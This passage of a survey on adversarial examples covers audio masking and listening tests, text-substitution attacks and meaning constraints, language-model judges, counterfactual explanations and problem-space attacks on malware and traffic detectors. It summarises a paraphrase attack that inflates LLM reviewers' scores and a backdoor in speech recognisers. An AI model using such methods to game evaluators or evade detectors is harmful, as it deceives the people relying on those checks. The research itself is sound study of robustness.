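4. For each masker, they estimate the level below which it hides other sounds. This level falls as the difference in frequency grows.
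5. They combine these levels with the threshold of hearing in silence to get a masking threshold, θ(k), for every frequency k.

The search then minimises

miss(x + δ) + α · (1/K) Σ max(0, L(k) − θ(k))

Here L(k) is the level of the perturbation at frequency k in decibels, K is the number of frequencies, and α sets the weight of the penalty. If the threshold at some frequency is 45 dB, a perturbation of 40 dB adds nothing to the sum and one of 50 dB adds 5. Attacks on tabular data use the same kind of penalty for the rule a ≤ b. The penalty replaces the norm, so the perturbation can be strong wherever the recording masks it.

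The penalty has weaknesses. It averages over 1,025 frequencies, so a single component 20 dB above the threshold adds only about 0.02, even though people might hear it as a whistle. The 96 dB scale assumes a particular playback volume, but a listener can turn the sound up. The calculation also leaves out temporal masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter ones just before or after it.

Researchers also often loosen the threshold, because a strict one makes attacks fail. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) tests tolerances of up to 40 dB, alongside an L2 limit. A 40 dB tolerance allows 10,000 times as much energy as the threshold, so a claim that an attack respects human hearing means little unless the tolerance is given.

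### Listening tests from 2018 to 2023

Schönherr and colleagues attacked Kaldi, a widely used speech recogniser, to make it transcribe a sentence of their choice. They measured success by the word error rate, which is the number of word replacements, deletions and insertions needed to turn the transcript into the chosen sentence, divided by the number of words in that sentence. A low rate means a successful attack, and the rate can exceed 100% if the transcript contains many extra words. The table gives results for speech after 500 search steps. "Excess" is the average amount by which the perturbation exceeded the masking threshold, and the SNR covers only successful attacks.

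| Tolerance | Word error rate | Excess | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing limit | 2.1% | 10.1 dB | 15.9 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.1% | 6.5 dB | 17.9 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.4% | 5.5 dB | 21.8 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.2% | 3.1 dB | 19.4 dB |

Tightening the tolerance from 20 dB to 0 dB reduced the excess but also lowered the SNR, so the perturbation became milder by the first measure but stronger by the second. With up to 5,000 steps, attacks still succeeded in at least 91 of 100 trials under the strict threshold, though every step can add noise.

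In the first listening test, 22 people typed what they heard through headphones in a soundproofed room. Their word error rate was 12.59% for original recordings and 12.61% for altered ones, and nobody made out the hidden sentences. This shows that the speech remained intelligible, but not that the changes were inaudible, since people can understand speech through audible noise.

In the second test, 30 people rated versions of speech, music and birdsong recordings from 0 to 100 against the original. Schönherr and colleagues excluded three who failed built-in checks. The remaining listeners rated attacks that used the masking threshold clearly above those that didn't, but they usually rated the original higher still. Altered versions often scored about as well as the original for only one recording, which was of birdsong.

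Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a newer recogniser, and succeeded on all 1,000 recordings they tried. They then recruited 80 people online, gave each one of three tasks, and excluded three people who failed simple checks. The comparison attack, by Carlini and Wagner, limits only the largest change to the waveform.

| Listeners' answer | Original recordings | Attack with masking | Carlini and Wagner |
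|---|---|---|---|
| "This recording contains noise" | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Picked the original from a pair | (50% by guessing) | 66% | 82% |
| "These two recordings are identical" | 85% | 76% | 24% |

The paper calls the attack imperceptible. The first row supports this for someone who hears a single recording without knowing the original, as a victim usually would. The difference between 19% and 23% wasn't statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence than passing an equivalence test. The other two rows show that some people could hear a difference when they could compare the recording with the original.

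A later study found that perturbations with a lower SNR can be harder to hear. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) compared an attack limited by L2 with one limited by a masking threshold. The average SNR was 22.7 dB for the L2 attack and 7.1 dB for the masked one, so the masked perturbations had roughly 37 times as much energy relative to the speech. Yet 25 listeners called 36% of the masked recordings clean, compared with 14% of the L2 ones, and ranked the masked attack best for quality among four attacks. They judged masked recordings identical to the original 44% of the time, compared with 0% for L2 recordings.

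Listeners could still often hear the perturbations in the masked recordings. They called 82% of the originals clean, and when they heard an original alongside a masked version, they identified the original 80% of the time. The sample was also small, since each person judged only two recordings of each kind on most questions.

### Scores that stand in for listeners

Listening tests are slow, so researchers often use computed scores instead. These are usually judged against the mean opinion score, the average of listeners' ratings on a scale that typically runs from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) was developed for telephone networks. It uses a model of hearing to compare a processed recording with the original and estimates the quality listeners would report, from about −0.5 to 4.5. STOI (short-time objective intelligibility) estimates how much of the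 speech people could understand, from 0 to 1. It compares how the energy in different frequency bands rises and falls in the two recordings. Speech with a steady hiss can therefore have a high STOI and a mediocre PESQ.

For music, the common scores agree poorly with listeners. In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) collected judgments from 200 volunteers on 18,000 pairs of original and altered clips. At least five people rated the similarity of each pair. In a second task, volunteers heard two altered versions of a clip and chose the one closer to the original.

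The rank correlation with the ratings was 0.18 for SNR and 0.35 for the best existing measure, which compares the responses of a neural network trained on music. The best measure's correlation with the choices from the second task was 0.44. Three measures designed for speech did about as badly as SNR. Liu and colleagues then trained their own network to give similar responses to a clip and its altered versions, and that network's correlation was 0.65.

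This study used noise, pitch shifts, speed changes and compression of the loudness range, none of them optimised to fool a model. Some changes were large, such as pitch shifts of up to five semitones. Playing music slightly faster moves every later note out of line with the original, which greatly lowers the SNR even if the music sounds much the same. The study may therefore underestimate how well SNR ranks attacks that only add noise. The study's own network also had the advantage of being trained on the same six kinds of change.

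PESQ did much better on speech in a listening test from June 2026. In *Attacking UTMOS* (Huang and Toda, 2026), 14 people each rated 80 samples, which included originals, samples with random noise and six kinds of attacked speech. The correlation between PESQ and the ratings was 0.90 for individual samples and 0.96 for the averages of the eight groups. The originals averaged 4.46 and the attacked groups between 1.96 and 3.61. Each attacked group scored significantly lower than the originals, so none of the attacks fully preserved quality. Such a wide range of quality makes a high correlation easier to achieve, and the result doesn't show that PESQ can detect very faint perturbations.

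The attacks in this test were designed to lower the score from UTMOS, a neural network that predicts listeners' ratings from a recording alone, without making the speech sound worse. Huang and Toda also tried the reverse and produced speech with a poor PESQ score but a high UTMOS score. They listened to these samples themselves but did not include them in the listening test. A limit based on UTMOS could therefore allow badly damaged speech. PESQ was not attacked here, so its good result might not hold against a search designed to exploit it.

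### Faint hiss and usable speech

Some recent papers accept that people may hear the perturbation. Nafez and colleagues analysed about four hours of Polish speech altered within their limit of 27 dB, and found an average STOI of 0.97 and an average PESQ of 3.0. They describe the perturbation as a steady background hiss that may be faintly audible in the pauses between words. They also call it "nearly imperceptible", but the PESQ score is a reason to doubt that. In Huang and Toda's test, groups of attacked recordings with a PESQ of 3.2 to 3.6 received ratings of 3.1 to 3.6, well below the 4.46 for the originals.

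In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) say they want audio that remains usable "rather than true imperceptibility". Their attack combines a masking penalty with L2 and L-infinity limits, and its SNR is between 16 and 18 dB. On one set of English recordings, it raised the average word error rate of nine recognisers from 2.5% to 61.3%, measured against what the speaker said. Slightly stronger random noise raised it only to 3.4%, so the errors depended far more on the form of the noise than on its energy.

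Zhang and colleagues asked 20 people to rate altered versions of four recordings from 0 to 5. The average was 3.01 for quality and 4.32 for how well the words matched the original. They cite research that treats scores above 3 as acceptable, but the margin of error is 0.28, so the true average for quality could be below 3. They compare the noise to that of a café or a street.

Whether it is enough for speech to remain usable depends on the perturbation's purpose. *E2E-VGuard* adds perturbations to recordings to protect speakers from voice cloning, and Zhang and colleagues also test their method for this use. Someone who alters their own recording only needs it to remain pleasant and clear, but an attacker who hides a command in a song may fail if the listener becomes suspicious.

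Intelligibility is also easy to confuse with inaudibility. *GhostWord* (2026) studies a backdoor, a hidden flaw planted during training that makes a recogniser fail when the audio contains a certain sound. Twenty listeners heard 50 recordings with that sound in one word, and rated the word clear or understandable in more than 94.7% of cases. Asked to pick the altered word from three candidates or answer "none", they were right 42.4% of the time. Guessing among the four answers would give 25%, though the paper describes the result as only modestly above guessing. Over 1,000 answers, a gap of 17 percentage points is strong evidence that people often heard the change.

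### Playing the sound in a room

All the listening tests so far used files that went directly into the recogniser. An attack on a smart speaker has to come out of a loudspeaker and cross a room to a microphone. The loudspeaker and microphone alter the balance of frequencies, the walls add echoes, and other sounds mix in. The recogniser also cuts the recording into windows at slightly different moments than the attacker planned for.

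Researchers simulate the echoes with a room impulse response, r, which is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single click. The recogniser then receives (x + δ) * r, where the asterisk stands for adding up a delayed and weakened copy of the sound for every echo. Since attackers rarely know the exact room, Qin and colleagues required their perturbations to work on average over many simulated rooms:

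average over r of miss((x + δ) * r) + α · masking penalty

This requirement conflicts with inaudibility. A perturbation that barely works in a clean file may fail when echoes blur it, and a stronger one is easier to hear. In simulated rooms, the nearly inaudible attacks from the earlier test never succeeded. Versions made for such rooms succeeded 63% of the time without the masking penalty and about 50% with it. Listeners heard noise in all the versions without the penalty, in 83% of those with it, and in 6% of the originals.

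Attacks are harder to carry out in real rooms than in simulated ones. Ettenhofer and colleagues played their recordings in a small office with the microphone 50 centimetres from the loudspeaker. In simulation, the attacks designed for rooms had come close to the intended sentence, with average word error rates of 26% and 37%. In the office, no attack in the main comparison produced the exact sentence. When the researchers narrowed the simulation to rooms whose echoes died away about as fast as in the office, the attack produced the exact sentence in 8.4% of playbacks, including every playback of two of the 50 recordings. An attacker would have to know the room to narrow the simulation in this way.

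Making a speech recogniser produce arbitrary errors is easier than making it output a chosen sentence. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) alters acoustic features of speech and uses a neural network to turn them back into sound, so the changes resemble speech more than they resemble added hiss. When the altered speech was played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded on smartphones, the recogniser's word error rate was still 78.23%. As evidence that the sound remains similar, the paper reports a correlation of 0.97 between the frequency patterns of one original and its altered version, but a single comparison can't show that people wouldn't notice the change.

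Compression creates a similar conflict even when the audio isn't played in a room, because a masked perturbation consists largely of sounds that MP3 encoding discards. When Schönherr and colleagues compressed their attacks, the recogniser no longer transcribed the hidden sentence correctly, but it didn't recover the original one either.

### Counterfactual explanations for audio models

Few counterfactual explanations exist for audio models, and several of them do not alter a recording. *MUSE-Explainer* (2025) makes musically meaningful changes to the notes in written scores, and describes itself as the first counterfactual explainer for its type of music model. *AudioGenX* (2025) explains models that generate sound from text by masking parts of the input and measuring how much the output changes.

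Kelly and Chockler (2026), in *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues*, come closer to finding a smallest change to a sound by searching for the frequencies that an audio classifier depends on. Changing one frequency out of 240,000 altered the classification 58% of the time, and the change could be practically inaudible. Such a change, like faint noise in an image, shows that the classifier is fragile but explains little about its decisions.

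*Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence* (2026) instead removes whole sounds, which people can hear and name. In one example, a recording contains a creaking door and footsteps, and the question is whether a door creaks. Removing the creak lowered the model's score for "yes" by 0.75, while removing the footsteps lowered it by 2.75. The model still answered "yes" without the creak, so its correct answer to the original recording did not depend on that sound.

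## Text: preserving meaning, grammar and fluency

Every change to a text adds, removes or replaces at least one visible character, so a text can't be changed imperceptibly the way a recording can. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, therefore ask what should count as an adversarial example in text.

The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect on meaning. Inserting "not" into "The film is good" adds only one word but reverses the meaning, while "I enjoyed this movie" shares no words with the original and is still positive. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi et al., 2019) gives the example of a program that identifies the gender of the person in a sentence. Deleting one letter turns "she" into "he", so the program is right to change its answer.

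Most attacks on text therefore try to preserve the meaning, assuming that the correct label will then stay the same. It usually does, but Morris and colleagues point out an exception. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a sentence but may change the correct label for a program that dates English by its style. They list four requirements that an altered text may have to meet, depending on its purpose: it keeps the meaning, stays grammatical, shares most of its characters with the original and doesn't look altered. Someone trying to get past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar, for example, whereas readers of a pirated document may know that it has changed and not care.

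### One sentence under five constraints

TextFooler, a 2019 attack, ranks the words of a text by their influence on a classifier's decision and replaces them with apparent synonyms until the decision changes. A classifier based on BERT, a 2018 language model, rated this sentence from a film review positive with 99.1% confidence: "Broomfield uncovers a story powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling with intrigue." TextFooler changed "powerful" to "pompous" and "intrigue" to "plots", and the rating became negative with 59.2% confidence. Most readers would take "a pompous story" as criticism, so the negative rating is arguably correct. Five common constraints do little to prevent such a result.

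Edit distance counts the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. It is 5 between "powerful" and "pompous" but 7 between "powerful" and "moving", although "moving" would have kept the praise. Many attacks use the number of changed words instead. In this example, 2 of 13 words change, or 15%, which is within the 25% limit that Zang and colleagues use.

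Word vectors are lists of numbers that represent words, arranged so that words with related uses get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖)

A cosine similarity of 1 means two word vectors point in the same direction. If both vectors have length 1, then ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v), so setting a minimum similarity is equivalent to setting a maximum L2 distance between them. TextFooler requires a similarity of at least 0.5, which allows an L2 distance of up to 1. It uses vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart, but "pompous" still passed the threshold.

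Sentence embeddings apply the same idea to a whole text. A neural network called an encoder turns each version into one vector, and the attack requires a minimum cosine similarity between the two vectors. The altered review also passed this check, perhaps because 11 of its 13 words were unchanged.

Grammar checkers look for errors like the one in "a grates, lanky flick", which TextFooler produced from "a grating, emaciated flick". The pompous story contains no such error.

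Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text. For n words, it is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wordᵢ | earlier words))

If the model gives every word in the 13-word sentence a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. If two substitutes each have a probability of 1 in 5,000 and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity doubles to about 102. In a 215-word review, the same two substitutes would raise it only to about 52, so a limit of 1.2 times the original perplexity would reject the short text and accept the long one. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether the meaning has changed, since "bad" is as ordinary a word as "good".

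### Why opposites look similar

Encoders often learn by predicting missing words or neighbouring sentences. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, explain that this training places opposites close together, because sentences like "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" fit the same contexts. According to *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), research has found the same weakness in newer encoders.

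*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using a long sentence about grants for former scholars. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96. When one of the two sentences was also negated, the similarity rose to 0.98, so a threshold of 0.97 would have rejected the harmless change and accepted the reversal of meaning.

Other tests gave similar results. In *Sentence Smith* (2025), antonyms accounted for about 31% of the cases in which a change of meaning fooled an encoder, negations for about 29%, and replacing a word with a more general one for about 9%. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) reports that some encoders could separate negated sentences from sentences with harmless extra words, but others could not. A model may still represent such differences in meaning internally. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026)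 found that small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations could tell synonyms from antonyms, while cosine similarity separated them poorly.

Herel and colleagues built an encoder from seven classifiers trained on labelled texts, so that sentences with opposite labels end up far apart. They report that up to 70% of the examples from existing attacks should be discarded because the meaning had changed. The rate of successful attacks that people judged to preserve the meaning was 1.2 to 5.1 times as high with their encoder as with the usual encoders. However, some of the seven classifiers were trained on film and business reviews, and two of the four test sets consisted of such reviews. On those sets, the constraint partly amounts to using a second sentiment classifier to check whether the sentiment has changed. The constraint may work less well for a task with no similar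 labelled data.

### What readers thought of published attacks

Morris and colleagues showed online workers original texts alongside versions altered by TextFooler or an older attack, GeneticAttack. The workers rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, where 3 means "not sure" and 4 means "agree". Earlier studies had often asked whether the two texts were "similar". That question produces higher ratings because people call sentences similar when they share most of their words.

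A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. In another test, workers read single sentences from film reviews and judged whether a computer had altered them. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The researchers then used people's ratings to set the thresholds. Based on ratings of word pairs, they raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9. With that limit in place, they generated examples at sentence similarities from 0.95 to 0.99. At 0.98, people agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. The researchers also rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. The table shows TextFooler's results against BERT with the original limits and the stricter ones.

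| Texts | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, strict limits | Success, original limits | Success, strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Under the strict limits, the attack failed to change the decision on the Broomfield sentence. In another review, replacing "film" with "films" in "Skip the film" changed the rating from negative to positive. This is a real adversarial example because any reader would still see the review as negative.

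Removing the word-vector limit had the largest effect, raising the success rate on the film-review sentences from 10.6% to 52.9%. The rate was 28.7% without the sentence limit and 11.6% without the grammar check. Differences in limits can also make one attack look better than another. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but when both searches used the same limits, GeneticAttack's did slightly better. It also needed far more queries to the model.

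The drop in success shows that most of the original attacks depended on changes people would not accept. It is weaker evidence that BERT is robust, because the attack only swapped single words, and an encoder that scores a harmless "very well" below a negation will discard some good examples along with the bad ones. Morris and colleagues leave open how BERT would perform on careful paraphrases.

By contrast, Zang and colleagues loosened the limits of GeneticAttack and asked people to label the resulting film-review sentences. Against BERT, success rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but the share of successful examples that kept their original label fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. The share of all attempts that both fooled the model and kept the label, calculated by multiplying the two figures, fell slightly from 49% to 47%. Against an older type of network, this share rose from 44% to 54%. Looser limits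 can therefore produce more real adversarial examples, but along with many false ones.

Their own attack takes substitutes from a dictionary that describes words by basic units of meaning. For "pie" in a sentence about a broken pie dish, the neighbours found with word vectors included "shoemaker", and a thesaurus had no synonyms. The dictionary had more than 60 substitutes, including "cake", "cheese" and "popcorn". Replacing "pie" with "popcorn" changes the meaning of the sentence but would not change the sentiment of a film review, so an attack on a sentiment classifier can use many changes that don't preserve the exact meaning.

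### Nine attacks and 378 readers

The designers of an attack usually test it on a few people. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) compared nine attacks that replace words, using 378 participants and more than 3,000 short reviews. Each participant first read five altered and five original texts, one at a time, labelling the sentiment of each and saying whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

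| Texts | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |

BAE and CLARE hide a word and use a language model to find replacements that fit the gap. Readers suspected the resulting texts less often than those from most other methods, but agreed with the original label only slightly more often than chance. This would be expected if "bad" fits the gap as well as "good". TextFooler's texts nearly always kept their label but often looked odd.

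When Zang and colleagues tested their own attack, PSO, participants gave 70.5% to 72.0% of its examples the original label and rated them almost as natural as real sentences. In the independent study, PSO attracted the most suspicion of the nine attacks. *SemAttack* (2022) also reports a good result from its designers' own test, in which people labelled 93.9% of altered business reviews correctly, based on a sample of 50. The texts and questions differed between these studies, so the gaps don't prove that the designers' tests were biased, but they are a reason to want independent tests.

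Participants who suspected a text identified 45% of the changed words, or 52% when they knew how many words had changed. Participants were more suspicious of texts with more changed words, but these texts were no more likely to lose their label. Dyrmishi and colleagues gave equal weight to different amounts of change, up to 40% of the words, so attacks that usually change fewer words may look more natural in practice. All the texts were in English, had at most 50 words and came from reviews.

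The findings on grammar are harder to interpret. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammatical errors did not make readers suspicious, because readers suspected 73.0% of the altered texts in the column headed "No" and 44.6% of those in the column headed "Yes". But the questionnaire asked whether a text respected the rules of grammar. If the columns contain the answers to that question, "No" means that the reader saw errors, and readers were more suspicious of texts with errors. This reading would also explain why CLARE had the most reported errors of any attack when readers saw a text alone, but the fewest when they compared it with the original. Either way, readers who compared both versions said that 40.6% of the altered texts contained new errors, while an automatic checker found errors in only 17.7%.

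Newer attacks still struggle with short texts. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, present one that needs only the classifier's final answer and scores candidates by a weighted sum of the number of changed words (0.50), sentence similarity (0.25), grammar (0.15) and perplexity (0.10). A candidate can therefore make up for lost meaning by changing fewer words. Ten volunteers gave the altered texts their original label 70.4% of the time for short film reviews and 90.6% for long ones. The attack changed about 12% of the words in the short reviews and 4% in the long ones, where the rest of the text usually still makes the verdict clear.

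### Paraphrases written by language models

A language model can rewrite a whole passage, which avoids the odd phrases that come from swapping words one at a time. Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, tested whether such rewriting could raise the scores that language models give to scientific papers. Only the abstract changes. The attack works as follows:

1. A language model writes eight paraphrases of the abstract.
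2. A filter discards any with a BERTScore below 0.85 or a perplexity above 1.2 times the original. BERTScore matches each word in one text to the most similar word in the other, using vectors that depend on context.
3. The reviewing model scores the paper several times with each remaining abstract.
4. The writing model sees the paraphrases and their scores and writes eight more. The cycle runs for 32 rounds, and the highest-scoring version wins.

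Kaneko used papers that conferences had not accepted. Under the instructions of one conference, which scores papers from 0 to 10, the average score rose from 4.2 to between 5.2 and 6.4, depending on which model wrote the paraphrases. Ordinary paraphrases raised it only to 4.6.

Three doctoral students rated 64 abstracts from 0 to 2 for meaning and naturalness. The attack averaged 1.73 for meaning and 1.70 for naturalness, compared with 1.67 and 1.63 for ordinary paraphrases. An attack that was not required to preserve meaning averaged 0.57 for meaning but 1.47 for naturalness, so fluent text does not necessarily preserve the original content.

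These ratings are much better than those for word swaps. A 2 stood for exactly the same meaning, so an average of 1.73 implies that between 13% and 27% of the ratings were lower. A small shift in an abstract, such as from "may improve" to "improves", can matter a great deal. A search that rewards higher review scores could favour such shifts, and Kaneko acknowledges that BERTScore may not fully capture whether two academic claims are equivalent. The difference between the attack and ordinary paraphrasing was not statistically significant, but as with the recordings and photographs, that doesn't prove the two are equally good.

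### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow, and texts with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings, so researchers increasingly ask a language model whether two texts mean the same thing. *perturber* (2026), a tool for rewriting text, combines such a judge with edit distance. Edit distance measures how much the rewrites differ from the originals, which matters because a high rate of preserved meaning is not informative if the text barely changes.

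Language models seem fairly good at judging labels. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to label altered reviews from five attacks. For their own attack, its labels matched the originals for 66.2% of the short reviews and 91.9% of the long ones. Volunteers' labels matched for a similar 70.4% and 90.6%, although the attack was allowed more queries when making the examples they saw. GPT-4o rated only 38% of the short reviews as fully understandable, so many of the reviews that kept their label were still unclear.

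Judging whether two texts have the same content is harder. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite messages and score how similar the rewrites were to the originals. When the researchers read the rewrites themselves, they found that some with high scores had lost most of the original content and others contained invented scenarios. Some rewrites were also milder than the originals, so a filter may have been right to let them through. Perplexity checks rarely caught the rewrites, because the text was fluent.

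Ratings of meaning preservation can also miss added content. In *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026), GPT-5 rated how well style changes preserved meaning, from −1 to 1. Reformatting an answer as bullet points and making it wordier both scored 1.000, even though a longer answer may well say more. Sentiment edits scored 0.887, and edits that made an answer sound more authoritative scored 0.717. The paper cites these scores as evidence that its edits preserve meaning, but 0.717 suggests that some of them changed the content.

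Judges can also reject good rewrites. The judge in the tests of *perturber* tended to treat a reorganised data file as a changed message, although the low score was based on very few examples. Judges are also open to attack. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's performance at judging long answers fell by 9% to 10% when individual characters in the answers were slightly changed. Kaneko found that reviewing models tended to score their own paraphrases higher, which is a good reason not to let a model judge its own rewrites.

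Checking whether the original and the rewrite entail each other is more specific and may help. One text entails another if everything in the second follows from the first. This check should expose the faults that Sultana and colleagues found, because a rewrite that has lost content no longer entails the original, and the original doesn't entail an invented scenario. In *D-Judge* (2026), the check agreed with people's judgements of 100 rewrites better than embedding similarity did. People judged that 90% of the rewrites it accepted kept the same practical information. Because the other 10% did not, people still need to read a sample.

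### Changing the meaning on purpose

A counterfactual explanation is supposed to change the meaning of the text. If a classifier labels a film review positive, the explanation should be a version that readers can see is negative, with as little else changed as possible. "A story pompous enough" is a failed attack but a reasonable start on such an explanation. "Skip the films" fools the classifier but doesn't show what counts as praise.

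Many recent methods ask a language model to edit the text, but one request often fails to change the classifier's prediction. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) therefore runs each edited text through the classifier and returns failures to the language model with feedback for another try. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, the words that most influenced its prediction or a written critique of the last attempt, for example. The process stops at the first success because further revision can undo it.

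Wang and colleagues judge the results by the share of texts whose label changes, the cosine similarity between the sentence embeddings, and perplexity. The table shows their results for news articles that Llama 3.3 70B edited so that BERT would assign them to a different topic, such as sport instead of business.

| Method | Label changed | Similarity to original | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request for a minimal edit | 41.6% | 0.707 | 57 |
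| Request that lists the most influential words | 52.6% | 0.694 | 122 |
| Repeated self-correction without outside feedback | 63.6% | 0.461 | 44 |
| iFlip with all three kinds of feedback | 97.5% | 0.460 | 66 |

It is hard to make few edits and keep the text fluent here. Telling the model which words to change kept the text fairly close to the original but produced by far the highest perplexity. This is understandable, because replacing the sporting terms in a match report with financial ones puts them in sentences written about sport. Self-correction produced the most fluent text but moved much further from the original. With another language model, Qwen3-32B, a single request kept the similarity at 0.864 but changed only 16.4% of the labels.

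Film reviews were much easier. With Llama, *iFlip* changed the label of every review at a similarity of 0.896 and a perplexity of 34, presumably because a few words of praise or blame can change the verdict while the plot and the actors stay the same. Papers on adversarial attacks cite similarity scores around 0.85 or 0.9 as evidence that the meaning has survived, but these edits scored about the same even though they were made to reverse it. Such scores are therefore weak evidence of preserved meaning, although the encoders differ and the numbers are not strictly comparable.

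None of these three measures distinguishes a good counterfactual from an adversarial example. Changing "film" to "films" would score well on all of them. Wang and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that their edits changed the real label, since training a classifier with the edits added to its data made the classifier more accurate on counterfactuals written by people. Readers who rated the edits also preferred *iFlip* to two of the other methods, but there were only three readers and they saw only ten articles.

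## Real objects behind the features, and the value of unrealistic tests

People can read an altered film review and judge whether it still makes sense, but an attack on a malware detector often produces nothing that anyone could read or run. The detector usually receives a summary of a program, such as the number of functions the program imports and how often each byte value occurs. If the attack changes only these numbers, there may be no working program that matches them.

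*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the problem space, the set of real objects such as programs or PDF files, from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers used to describe them. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into its features, x = φ(z). For software, this mapping usually can't be reversed, because many programs can share the same features and some combinations of features match no program. An attacker also can't use gradients to calculate which edit to a program would move its features in the desired direction. Images are easier, because the features are the pixels and an attacker can set each one separately.

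Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, give an example from malicious PDF detection. A search may switch on the feature for an extra object and reduce the file size in the same step, but adding an object alone makes a file larger. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) argues that experts should deal with adversarial examples when they design the feature mapping, because general-purpose models can't exploit the structure of programs.

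### Side effects of a real change

Changing an object can change several of its features at once. For example, *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) describes network traffic records in which the column for the number of bytes must equal the product of the columns for the number of connections and the bytes per connection.

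Suppose a traffic record shows 10 connections, 5,000 bytes and 500 bytes per connection, and a detector flags any record whose score, bytes/100 − 2 × connections, is at least 27. This record scores 50 − 20 = 30, so the detector flags it. If an attack raises the number of connections to 12 and changes nothing else, the score falls to 26 and the record passes. But 12 connections at 500 bytes each would total 6,000 bytes, not 5,000, so no real traffic could produce this record.

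A computer that really opens two more connections also sends more data. If each new connection carries 200 bytes, the record becomes 12 connections, 5,400 bytes and 450 bytes per connection. The score is then 54 − 24 = 30, and the detector still flags the traffic.

Pierazzi and colleagues write the features of the altered object z' as

φ(z') = x + δ + η

Here δ is the intended change and η contains the side-effect features, which change only because the object has to remain valid. In the example, where the columns are connections, bytes and bytes per connection, δ is (2, 0, 0) and η is (0, 400, −50). The side effects don't follow the model's gradient, so they can help or hinder the attack. They also depend on the object. Adding the same two connections to a record with 20 connections of 100 bytes raises the bytes per connection by 9 instead of lowering them by 50.

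Some attacks on tabular data make a simple version of the same correction, using a solver to project a record onto the set of records that satisfy a list of rules. But the solver needs explicit rules, and nobody can list in advance every consequence of editing a program.

### Four constraints on real attacks

Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone who designs an attack on real objects to state four constraints:

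- **Available transformations** are the edits the attacker can make automatically. For example, an attacker may be able to add parts but not remove any.
- **Preserved semantics** means that the object still does what it did before. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the definition relies on a set of tests that both versions must pass with the same results.
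- **Plausibility** means that a person who inspects the object takes it for an ordinary one. Checking this usually requires people.
- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the change survives routine steps that involve no machine learning, such as compressing an image, filtering noise or deleting code that never runs.

In an extended version of the paper, Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) replace the last constraint with "absent artifacts", which means the altered object shouldn't contain telltale traces. The two versions of the constraint overlap but are not identical, because a change can leave an obvious trace and still survive compression.

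The list doesn't include a small norm, and Tong and colleagues explain why a norm is a poor substitute for preserved function. Inserting many no-op instructions into a file changes its features a lot but not what it does, whereas removing a single tag can stop it from working.

### What a test on features can prove

Testing the features alone can still rule out real attacks. If a real altered object fools the model, the change in its features is itself a successful attack in feature space, and that change obeys every feature rule that follows from the four constraints. So if no permitted change to the features can fool the model, no real attack can either. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a successful feature-space attack is a necessary condition for a real one.

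The reverse holds only if the attacker can turn every permitted change in the features into a real object with exactly those features. This is roughly true of digital images but rarely of software. A successful attack on a program's features is therefore a warning that a real attack might exist.

Both results assume that the feature rules are correct, and rules mined from data often forbid records that are possible.

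### Training on examples that could not exist

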